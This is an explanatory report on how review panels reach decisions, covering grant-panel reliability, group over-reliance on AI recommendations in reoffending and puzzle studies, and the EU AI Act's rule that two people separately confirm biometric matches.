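The video panel was the quickest, and its reviewers changed their scores least often. Both results match those from the telephone panels. But the second in-person panel changed its scores almost as rarely, and the video panel was smaller than the others, which alone could have shortened its discussion. The video panel's agreement and average score fell within the range of the in-person panels. One video panel is too few to establish how video affects review.

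Before the meetings, assigned reviewers on the same panel hardly agreed, with an average alpha of 0.09. After discussion, it was 0.55. Agreement between different panels fell from 0.23 before discussion to 0.10 after it. For the final scores of whole panels, agreement between panels was −0.05, so knowing one panel's score for an application did not help predict another's.

One application, filed under the pseudonym Molloy, shows how two panels can score the same proposal differently. Before discussion, the assigned reviewers in each of the first two in-person panels gave it an average score of 3.0. After the first panel's discussion, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4. The chair then commented that the panel had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was still a very favourable score. One reviewer switched to a 5, and the other two immediately followed. That panel's final score was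 50. The second panel's was 30, which reviewers would normally take as a sign of a very promising project.

Pier and colleagues call this kind of exchange "score calibration talk". They counted 15 times when one member challenged another's score, and the panels with more challenges also changed more scores. With only four panels, this is weak evidence that challenges cause changes. The transcript of the Molloy discussion is more persuasive, because the reviewers changed their scores within seconds of the chair's remark and nobody had offered a new fact about the research.

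The evidence that discussion drives panels apart is weaker than the evidence that it fails to bring them together. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel score for the same application grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after, on a nine-point scale, but this result comes from 12 applications and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The procedure may also have exaggerated the growth. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the initial scores in the comparison were close together and had more room to spread out than to converge.

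### Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy

These four panels did not tend to reach the same answer when they discussed the same application. Much of the agreement within each panel must therefore have come from something other than finding the right answer, though members who agree after a long discussion may feel that they have found it.

Part of the agreement within a panel probably came from members settling on what the scores mean. NIH describes each score with a single adjective, such as "outstanding" or "excellent", and leaves reviewers to decide how they differ. A panel that works out its own interpretation will score consistently, but another panel may work out a different one. Part of the agreement also came from the rule that members who had not reviewed an application should stay within the range of the three assigned reviewers' final scores or tell the panel that they had gone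 outside it.

A more favourable explanation is that each panel pooled different knowledge. One may have included an expert who recognised a flaw in the Molloy application that nobody on the other panel could have seen. In that case, that panel's harsher score was the better one, and the discussion worked as intended by bringing the expert's knowledge to the rest of the panel. But the members of the other panel also agreed with each other, and they could not have told from their agreement that they had missed something.

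In four other studies cited by Bieri and colleagues, two independent panels made the same decision on 65% to 83% of applications. Two panels that each funded a quarter of applications at random would agree on about 63%.

Researchers have also compared panel scores with how the funded projects turned out. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list several studies that found no association between an application's ranking and how its publications later fared, and two that found a weak one. These studies may underrate the panels, because citations are a rough measure of good science and most rejected projects never happen, so the comparisons usually cover only applications that panels already thought were good. Guthrie and colleagues report the view that reviewers can pick out the top 20% to 30% of applications but not the top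 10%.

The telephone panels' steady reliability of 0.84 to 0.87 therefore shows that people can reach a consensus by telephone as readily as in person, but not that they were right as often. A hospital that wants evidence beyond its panel's own agreement could give a second panel some of the same transcripts and compare the verdicts. Pier and colleagues similarly suggest that every grant panel in a field score the same set of standard applications, so that each could see whether it was unusually harsh or lenient.

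### How many reviewers a panel needs

One remedy for such wide disagreement is to average the scores of more reviewers. How much this helps depends on the reliability of a single reviewer. Guthrie and colleagues cite estimates of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research, although a few studies found much higher figures. The psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues agreed with each other about as little.

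The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where r is the reliability of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, and ten reach 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71.

The formula works because errors partly cancel out. A reliability of 0.2 means that for every unit of variation due to real differences between applications there are four units of error, which here means differences between reviewers. Averaging ten reviewers divides the error by ten, to 0.4 units, and 1 / 1.4 is again 0.71. Each further reviewer removes less error than the one before:

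| Reviewers | Reliability of their average if r = 0.2 | Reliability of their average if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The last column suggests that clearer criteria could be a cheaper remedy than a bigger panel. If they raised each reviewer's reliability from 0.2 to 0.4, six reviewers would do as well as sixteen did before. Training may also help. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) reports that training materials have improved grant reviewers' understanding of the scoring system.

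The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Adding reviewers does not cancel out correlated errors. Discussion breaks the assumption because reviewers who have persuaded one another no longer make independent errors. Gallo and colleagues applied the formula to scores that about ten members gave after discussion and calculated a reliability of 0.98. The arithmetic is correct, but because the scores were not independent, the figure greatly overstates how well a second panel would reproduce the first one's results.

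Those ten members had not all studied each application, either. In the 2020 survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, some of the 671 recent panel members complained that people who were not assigned to an application had no time to read it and sided with the reviewer they liked best. Only 9.4% of the scientists invited responded, so such complaints may be more or less common than they seem. But if only two members have read an application and r is 0.2, their independent scores have a combined reliability of 0.33, and eight more votes from members who heard them discuss it may add little. A hospital panel of five gets the full benefit of its size only if all five read the transcripts.

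Studies of real panels give different answers about the ideal size, partly because they measure different things. Shepherd and colleagues describe a Canadian competition in which 11 reviewers ranked all 32 proposals and pairs of reviewers also scored them. The two methods agreed poorly about which proposals to fund, with a kappa of 0.36, and the researchers estimated that a consistent ranking needed at least ten reviewers. Sorrell, McArdle and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications*, found no detectable benefit from using more than four outside reviewers. But they measured how much the reviewers' scores influenced a funding board's decisions, not whether different reviewers would have given the same scores.

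### Panels that went fully online

The largest study of a move online concerns the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which funds researchers and their training. Three reviewers separately score each proposal from 0 to 100, then meet to agree on a consensus score. In 2016, two of the programme's schemes replaced in-person meetings with remote ones. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 75,000 proposals from 2007 to 2018 and found that the change made little difference. In the larger scheme, the average consensus score was 79.6 in the last two years of in-person meetings and 79.0 in the first three years of remote ones.

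Pina and colleagues also found little change in how closely reviewers agreed, but they calculated agreement from the scores that reviewers gave separately before the meetings, which they always did remotely. The result is therefore not evidence about the meetings. The consensus scores are the better test, although they had little room to change whether panels met in person or by telephone. Over the whole period, half of them were within two points of the average of the three separate scores, and 96% were within ten.

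The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research moved its funding committees online in 2020 because of the pandemic. *Exploring virtual funding committee practices* (2024) is based on recordings of nine of these meetings, supplemented by 30 interviews and a survey. One programme eligible for the study funds AI tools for health care, so its committee's work is unusually close to AI review. The researchers concluded that online committees can reach fair and transparent decisions, but they were concerned about fatigue, engagement and cohesion, especially when new members join.

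The study had no in-person meetings for comparison, and only 50 committee members answered the survey, short of the target of at least 160. Its conclusion about fairness is therefore based on the impressions of observers and participants, and does not show whether the same committees would have funded the same projects if they had met in person.

The concern about new members fits an older worry about trust. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* (Steiner Davis, Conner and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which teams took longer to build trust by video than in person. It also reports critics' fears that online panels debate less productively and struggle to resolve major disagreements. A nurse who has never met the rest of a hospital panel may hesitate to tell a senior psychiatrist that his score is too generous. An organisation whose panel normally meets online could hold a new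 member's first meeting in person, when travel is most likely to be worth the cost.

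## Groups that see an AI recommendation when they predict reoffending

A panel that reviews an AI system may be shown a machine's answer, which juries and grant reviewers lack. The hospital could use a second AI model to label each of the chatbot's transcripts safe or unsafe, and show the panel those labels. Every member would then see the same label for each transcript, perhaps before anyone had spoken.

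When every panel member sees the same AI recommendation, correlated errors become more likely, because a wrong recommendation can push the whole panel towards the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use language models for second opinions, argues similarly that in a pair, a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Researchers call accepting a wrong AI recommendation over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one under-reliance.

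### Groups and individuals with the same algorithm

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested whether groups handle AI recommendations better than individuals do. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, each with eight details such as age, race, current charge and earlier offences. They also saw whether COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used, predicted that the defendant would reoffend within two years, and then made their own prediction. The researchers knew what had happened to each defendant, but participants could not prove to one another that an answer was right.

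The 326 participants were members of the public recruited online. 93 worked alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three. Group members discussed each case by text chat, using animal avatars instead of names, and had to agree on a prediction. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned the outcomes, so they saw that COMPAS got three wrong. They then judged six more without feedback, for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer.

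| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 63% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 53% | 68% |
| Confidence when rightly overruling COMPAS (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 |
| Correct predictions for Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct predictions for White defendants | About 62% | 58.7% |

Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but groups accepted significantly more of the recommendations, both right and wrong. Accepting more wrong recommendations nearly cancelled the gain from accepting more correct ones. COMPAS predicted correctly for 57% of the defendants in the pool. In 100 such cases, groups would accept 43 of the 57 correct recommendations and overrule 14 of the 43 wrong ones, for 57 correct decisions. Individuals would accept 36 of the correct ones and overrule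 20 of the wrong ones, for 56.

Discussion made people more willing to follow the algorithm but not noticeably better at telling its good advice from its bad. Individuals accepted correct recommendations 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups accepted them 8 points more often.

If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, groups would have been right in about 72% of their decisions and individuals in 61%. But groups would still have accepted 68% of the algorithm's mistakes, and a safety panel exists largely to catch such mistakes. People might accept even more of them if they knew that the tool was usually right.

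Individuals were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but groups were not. The difference in confidence between groups and individuals was significant only when they were right to overrule it. A group that has found a good reason to reject a recommendation may therefore defend its decision more firmly than one person would.

It is less clear whether groups were fairer than individuals. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, compared with 11% of the White ones. Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, and groups were 1.8 points less accurate. But groups narrowed the gap partly by being less accurate than individuals for White defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other six measures of fairness, such as how often they predicted that Black and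 White defendants would reoffend.

Chiang and colleagues also asked participants, once they had learned the outcomes, to divide responsibility among themselves, the AI and any teammates on a pie chart. On a scale where 1 means an equal share, individuals gave themselves 1.10 for correct decisions and the AI 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and the AI 0.96. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that people in groups shifted more of the blame to the AI. Relative to an equal share, group members did give the AI more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, which could lead a long-running panel to trust a tool more than its record justifies.

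### How one recommendation can sway a group

Suppose the second AI model applies the label "safe" to the chatbot's reply to the woman who had stopped taking her antidepressants. That label could influence the panel in three ways.

The AI recommendation may first act as an anchor. Before anyone speaks, each member starts from the AI's rating of "safe" and looks for a reason to reject it. The nurse, who might have noticed the cancelled prescription first, notices the helpline number instead.

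During the discussion, panelists can start to treat the model's label as an extra vote. For example, if an engineer thinks a reply was safe and a psychiatrist disagrees, they are evenly split. When the engineer points out that the model also labeled it safe, he starts to look like part of a two-to-one majority.

If neither the engineer nor the psychiatrist persuades the other, the panel can also agree on the model's label and move on to the next transcript. Neither has to give way, and nobody has to find the model's reasoning convincing.

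To estimate roughly how much an extra vote could matter, suppose three people decide independently and each has a 53% chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, the rate for individuals in the experiment.

| Members who would accept it | Chance | If the majority decides | If the AI has a vote and wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 15% | Accept | Accept |
| Two | 40% | Accept | Accept |
| One | 35% | Reject | Accept |
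| None | 10% | Reject | Reject |

Three people deciding by simple majority would accept about 55% of wrong recommendations, barely more than one person would alone. If the AI's answer counted as a fourth vote and also settled ties, the group would accept about 90%. The real groups, nearly half of them pairs, accepted 68%. This is consistent with groups settling some of their disagreements in the AI's favor, but far from all of them.

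The chat logs contain signs of all three processes. Many groups began by discussing the recommendation, though the software encouraged this by displaying it as the first message in every chat. Some participants cited it to support their own view. In one group, a participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

These messages are direct evidence that some groups used COMPAS as an extra vote or a way to end an argument. But Chiang and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how often this happened. The case for anchoring is weaker. Individuals also saw the recommendation before they decided, so anchoring explains the groups' greater reliance on it only if discussion strengthened the effect. The researchers also did not record anyone's opinion before the recommendation appeared, so they could not trace how opinions changed.

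Other messages show a group rejecting a recommendation after one member objected that the defendant was only on a second offence and had committed the first as a juvenile. The others soon agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when all their members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a strong reason to. Their participants rarely had grounds for a strong opinion. In a pilot study without the algorithm, people were right about only 47.5% of these defendants. A psychiatrist reading a conversation about suicide should have firmer grounds for disagreeing with an AI.

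People may also defer to an algorithm because their organisation seems to expect it. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, argue that algorithms gain legitimacy at work, which creates social pressure to follow them even among people who aren't convinced that the algorithm's judgment is better than their own. In their four studies, people conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-life effects. This is mildly encouraging for a hospital panel, whose members know that patients will use the chatbot.

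### An AI that argues against the AI

One possible remedy is to have someone argue against the recommendation. Human devil's advocates often sound unconvincing because they don't believe what they are saying. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model much less capable than current ones.

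The experiment had 350 participants in groups of two or three, 120 groups in all, who again discussed by text chat whether defendants would reoffend. This time each participant made a private prediction before seeing the AI's, and each group decided its prediction by majority after the discussion. The researchers trained the AI and deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of the training data. In the group tasks, the AI's predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had practised only on the kinds of defendant in the training data, so they had no warning of this weakness.

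Some of the devil's advocates argued against the AI's prediction, and others argued against the view that most of the group held at the start. Each type had two versions. One posted three short objections at the beginning and nothing after that. The other read every message and challenged any writer who was analysing the case and agreed with the position it opposed. Another 24 groups had no devil's advocate.

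Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the interactive one that challenged the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.269. Since the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong decision is at most 0.5, this is a gain of no more than about 7 percentage points. The interval almost reaches zero, and the researchers tested the four versions on several measures, so the gain could be due to chance.

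None of the versions significantly reduced the acceptance of wrong recommendations, which was the main reason to try them. The improvement also came mostly from the familiar kinds of defendant. There was no reliable benefit for Black defendants with few earlier offences, about whom the AI was usually wrong. The devil's advocate knew the AI's prediction but nothing about the data behind it, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that knowing about the data might have helped. A hospital could tell its own devil's advocate which kinds of patient were missing from the vendor's tests.

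Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, but rated their own performance lowest of any condition. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. If the gain in accuracy is real, an organisation that chose a procedure by asking panel members how well they had done might reject the one that worked. The model sometimes repeated the same argument until people ignored it.

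### Teams that can check the answer

Groups may resist bad advice better when a member can show that it is wrong. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave master's students 19 logic puzzles to solve in person. Twenty-two students worked alone with an AI, and the rest worked in teams of four. The paper reports six teams, but its figures imply seven. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were all right, so that the students would learn to trust the AI.

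The students who worked alone ended with 69% of the puzzles correct, about the same as the AI's 68%. The teams reached between 75% and 79%. Team members were also less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, the reverse of the result for predictions about defendants.

A plausible explanation is that answers to logic puzzles can be proved correct. One student who sees the flaw in the AI's reasoning can show it to the others, whereas nobody in the chatroom could prove that a defendant would not reoffend. But the teams also met in person, knew the same course material and had each answered privately first, and any of these could have helped. With so few teams, the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

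*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments, one in person and one online. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. The in-person and online teams did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they changed their minds. A sample of nine teams is large enough to detect only a very large difference, so this is weak evidence that the medium doesn't matter.

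People and AI together did better than either alone. Teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%. These figures are not comparable with the 68% for COMPAS, because that figure includes cases in which the group would have made the same mistake without advice.

The quiz teams were most vulnerable when one of the two AI systems agreed with their wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time, and strong teams were especially prone to this. The systems' confidence scores helped little, because when people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher AI confidence worked about as well as guessing. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and helped teams drop wrong answers 12% more often. A panel could similarly require its AI model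 to quote the words in a transcript that led to each verdict, so that members can check them.

### When the AI has facts that the group lacks

An AI's answer can also help a group that would otherwise agree on the wrong option. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a hidden profile, a task in which each person starts with only some of the relevant facts. Some teams worked without AI, while others could consult a ChatGPT-based team member that had either all the facts or only some of them.

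Teams with the fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than teams without one. Teams with the partly informed AI did not, and they tended to mistrust it. According to a summary by the University of Mannheim, the fully informed AI consistently recommended the option people had rejected most strongly, which helped them move away from their first preferences.

The benefit therefore depended on what information the AI had. If the hospital's second model was given only the vendor's test report, it will miss whatever the report leaves out, just as a panel that discussed only that report would. Its agreement with the members would then add no protection, however thorough its explanation seemed. The chair would need to find out which documents the model had received before deciding how much weight to give its conclusion.

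AI can also assist a discussion without giving members a recommendation to rely on. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) randomly assigned 1,475 people in 281 groups to discuss a hidden profile with a language model as facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, or no help. The language model increased the amount of information that groups shared, mainly by drawing in the least active members. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final decision. A facilitator of this kind can't supply facts that nobody mentions.

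### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a recommendation works as an anchor, the obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see it, so that they have their own opinion to compare with the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which refers to techniques that make people think a case through before they accept an answer. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI.

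*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a less hopeful result from a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

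Some of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which did not improve their performance overall. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely's commentary gives no margin of error for this gap, so it is safer to conclude that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

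Changing the order in which people form an opinion and see the machine's might fail because it can't give them knowledge they lack. A physician who can't tell two heart sounds apart will have only a weak opinion, whether they form it before or after seeing the machine's. In that final stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, which made it harder to know what to trust. The failure was more sudden than most real failures, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

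The trial tested individuals. In a group, judging first could also help by revealing disagreement before the AI's answer gives members a reason to stop arguing. Natali and colleagues had students answer puzzles privately and then discuss them in teams. Some teams saw the AI's answer before discussing each puzzle, and others saw it afterward. The teams that talked first were misled by the AI less often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Their final answers were 75% correct, compared with 79% for the teams that saw the AI's answer first.

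That difference is far too small to mean anything with six or seven teams. Teams that talked first also had one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two. Natali and colleagues suspect that the early discussion made people less willing to change their minds, which would match the quiz teams' reluctance to give up a shared mistake. If so, a panel might do better to collect private judgements, reveal the AI's answer, and only then open the discussion. Nobody has tested this on a large number of groups.

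Neely suggests a check that works with any order, in which an organisation plants known errors among the AI's outputs and measures how many its reviewers catch. The hospital could falsely label some plainly dangerous replies "safe" and count how many the panel lets through.

### Advice from several AI systems

A panel could also consult more than one AI system, in the hope that one would catch another's mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people who worked individually. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right about 70% of the test cases and gave a short written explanation with its advice.

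Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. People relied too much on the advice when the advisers largely agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them less able to judge whom to follow.

A unanimous answer from several advisers is more reliable than one adviser's answer only if the advisers make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 34% of cases and all three wrong in 3%, so a unanimous answer will be correct about 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will be unanimous in every case and still right only 70% of the time. People who see three matching answers can't tell whether the advisers' errors are independent. The advisers in this experiment had learned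 from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped somewhat.

Members of a panel may treat agreement among AI models much as they would treat agreement among colleagues. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) found no significant difference between human and AI advisers in how people weighed the majority's view against its accuracy. If the hospital's three AI models all come from one developer, a panel could therefore count their matching verdicts as three separate opinions, when together they may provide little more evidence than one. Before showing those verdicts to a panel, the hospital could run the models on transcripts with known faults to see whether they miss the same ones.

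## The EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses certain AI systems to identify people by their faces or voices may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. These reviewers form a small panel, but the rule doesn't require them to deliberate. This raises the question of how much a panel gains from discussion and how much from simply having more than one judgement.

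### What the rule requires

The rule covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their face, voice or other bodily traits with a database, typically without their active involvement. *Recital 17* of the Act excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the software that unlocks a phone.

In examples from the European Commission, the rule covers a system used after a stadium fight to compare faces from the cameras with a database and find the offenders. It does not cover a camera at the gate that looks for banned fans, because people step in front of it themselves to get in. A fan whom the gate camera mistakes for someone else could therefore be sent home without two people confirming the match.

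According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, an organisation may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article does not define these terms further.

The word "separately" means that the law requires two checks, so two people who talk over a match and record a joint answer have made only one. But the article does not define "separately", and a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already ticked "same person" might formally satisfy the rule while adding little protection. *Recital 73*, which sets out the reasons for the rule, allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones. One of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic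 entries in the system's log can serve as the record.

The rule exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum only where the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could still remove much of the rule's effect, because several of the Commission's examples of covered systems involve police work, such as identifying a suspected burglar from a private security camera.

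No organisation has to follow the rule yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, set the start date at 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Nobody yet knows how the rule works in practice, so the case for it is based on arithmetic and experiments.

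### The arithmetic of double checking

Suppose the stadium's system wrongly matches a man to a known offender, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing such a mistake. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so adding the second reviewer cuts the false matches that get through by four-fifths.

In practice a lookalike who fools one person will often fool the next. Let p be each reviewer's miss rate, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same cases. To find how often both miss, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of such a score is p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus p². Since r is the covariance divided by the variance,

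chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a false match is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers. When the first reviewer misses a false match, the second also misses it 60% of the time, rather than the 20% expected if they were independent. A single reviewer who missed 10% of false matches would give slightly better protection than these two.

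Because both people must confirm a match, the rule also lets one mistaken "no" block a true match. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to wrongly reject 20% of true matches, with the same correlation between reviewers.

| Correlation between errors | False matches that both confirm | True matches that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
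| 0.75 | 16% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

An organisation that loses a third of its true matches will be tempted to call in a third person whenever the first two disagree. This might be lawful, because Article 14 requires "at least two" confirmations and doesn't specify what happens if someone else rejects the match. But it turns the rule into a majority vote. If errors are independent, the share of false matches that get through would rise from 4% to 10.4%, and the share of true matches lost would fall from 36% to 10.4%. That trade may be reasonable if a wrong match leads to a letter asking for an explanation, but bad if it leads to an arrest.

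### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

Both reviewers usually see the same blurred camera frame, cropped in the same way, beside the same database photograph. The system searches the database for the most similar face, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes, which are also the hardest cases for people.

Training can have a similar effect. If both reviewers have learned to compare ears, both will struggle when a hat covers the ears of the man on camera.

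A confidence score influences both reviewers in the same direction. If the screen shows 97%, each may start out expecting to confirm the match, much as the groups who saw COMPAS's predictions accepted many of its mistakes. Expertise does not reliably prevent this. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

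Even so, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends displaying confidence scores. A low score can warn a reviewer to look harder, and hiding scores altogether would remove that warning. One compromise would be to show the score to only one of the two reviewers, so that the other can judge the match without being influenced by it.

### Pairs who talk and pairs who never meet

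Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had pairs of students discuss two photographs and agree on whether they showed the same person. Pairs were more accurate than students who worked alone. Students who gave their answers aloud to an experimenter did no better than those who worked alone, so the mere presence of another person does not explain the gain.

A pair could do well just by following its better member. To check this, Dowsett and Burton tested 36 students alone and then in 18 pairs, using difficult photographs of male models. The pairs got 86.7% right, while their better members had averaged 80.6% alone. Some of those better members probably got lucky on the first test, so the comparison may understate the gain from pairing. In an easier test, the pairs scored 93.9% and their better members 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

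Dowsett and Burton credited the improvement to discussion, but did not compare it with what the same two people would have achieved by answering separately. Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in a research poster. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that someone gives a higher "same person" rating to a randomly chosen true match than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Individuals averaged 0.86 and pairs who talked averaged 0.91. The researchers also averaged the ratings of pairs who never met, and these pairs beat individuals too and did not differ from the pairs who talked.

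The gain therefore seems to come from having two judgements, and the conversation seems to add little or nothing. This supports the EU's choice of separate checks, which are also easier to arrange than a meeting.

A second person is also worth more than a second look. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session, on a scale from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"). They then averaged ratings from the same person or from different people:

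| Ratings combined | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One person, once | 81.8% |
| One person, twice | 82.8% |
| One person, three times | 84.0% |
| Two people | 84.9% |
| Three people | 88.5% |

Ratings from two different people had an average correlation of 0.54, and repeated ratings from the same person had a correlation of about 0.7. These figures cannot be used as r in the formula, because they describe all the ratings, including the many correct ones, rather than only the errors. The lower correlation between people explains why a second person helps more than a second rating from the same person, since combining ratings improves accuracy only when the ratings differ.

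Participants also became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on. They recognised 78.7% of the false matches in the first round but only 69.5% in the third. If both of the stadium's reviewers work through a long queue in the same order, they will be most lenient on the same cases. Giving them the queue in different orders would reduce this overlap without adding work.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match, which is stricter than averaging their answers. If one person answers "definitely same" (6) and the other "probably different" (2), the average is 4, which counts as "same", but the second answer would not count as a confirmation under Article 14. The EU rule should therefore stop more false matches than averaging does, but also reject more true ones. For larger groups, *Face matching as a majority* (Kramer and Javorková, 2025) found in three tests that following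 the majority was the best way to combine separate answers, but two people who disagree have no majority.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, whereas the law requires competent reviewers. Professional experience may help less than one would hope. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport-issuing officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and in a second test they did as poorly as students.

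Individual accuracy varies widely, from 57.5% to 98.8% in Carragher and Hancock's first round, so testing staff and choosing the best should help. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that such selection brought surprisingly modest gains on a realistic task, and that statistically combining the team members' decisions brought larger ones, so an organisation has reason to do both.

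These results apply to only part of an AI panel's work. Two people looking at the same photographs have the same information, so they have little to tell each other. Much the same is true of two clinicians deciding whether a chatbot's reply contains a dangerous dose, and they could reasonably work apart. But a pharmacist and an engineer who know different things about the chatbot need to share what they know, because averaging their separate verdicts would not combine it.

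### Whether a duty of human review gives false assurance

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green argued that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Yet requiring oversight makes a system look safe, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

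The worry with biometric matching is that a city will buy a system that often misidentifies people and answer its critics by pointing to the two reviewers. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the safeguard is weak and the system still endangers residents.

Green proposed moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

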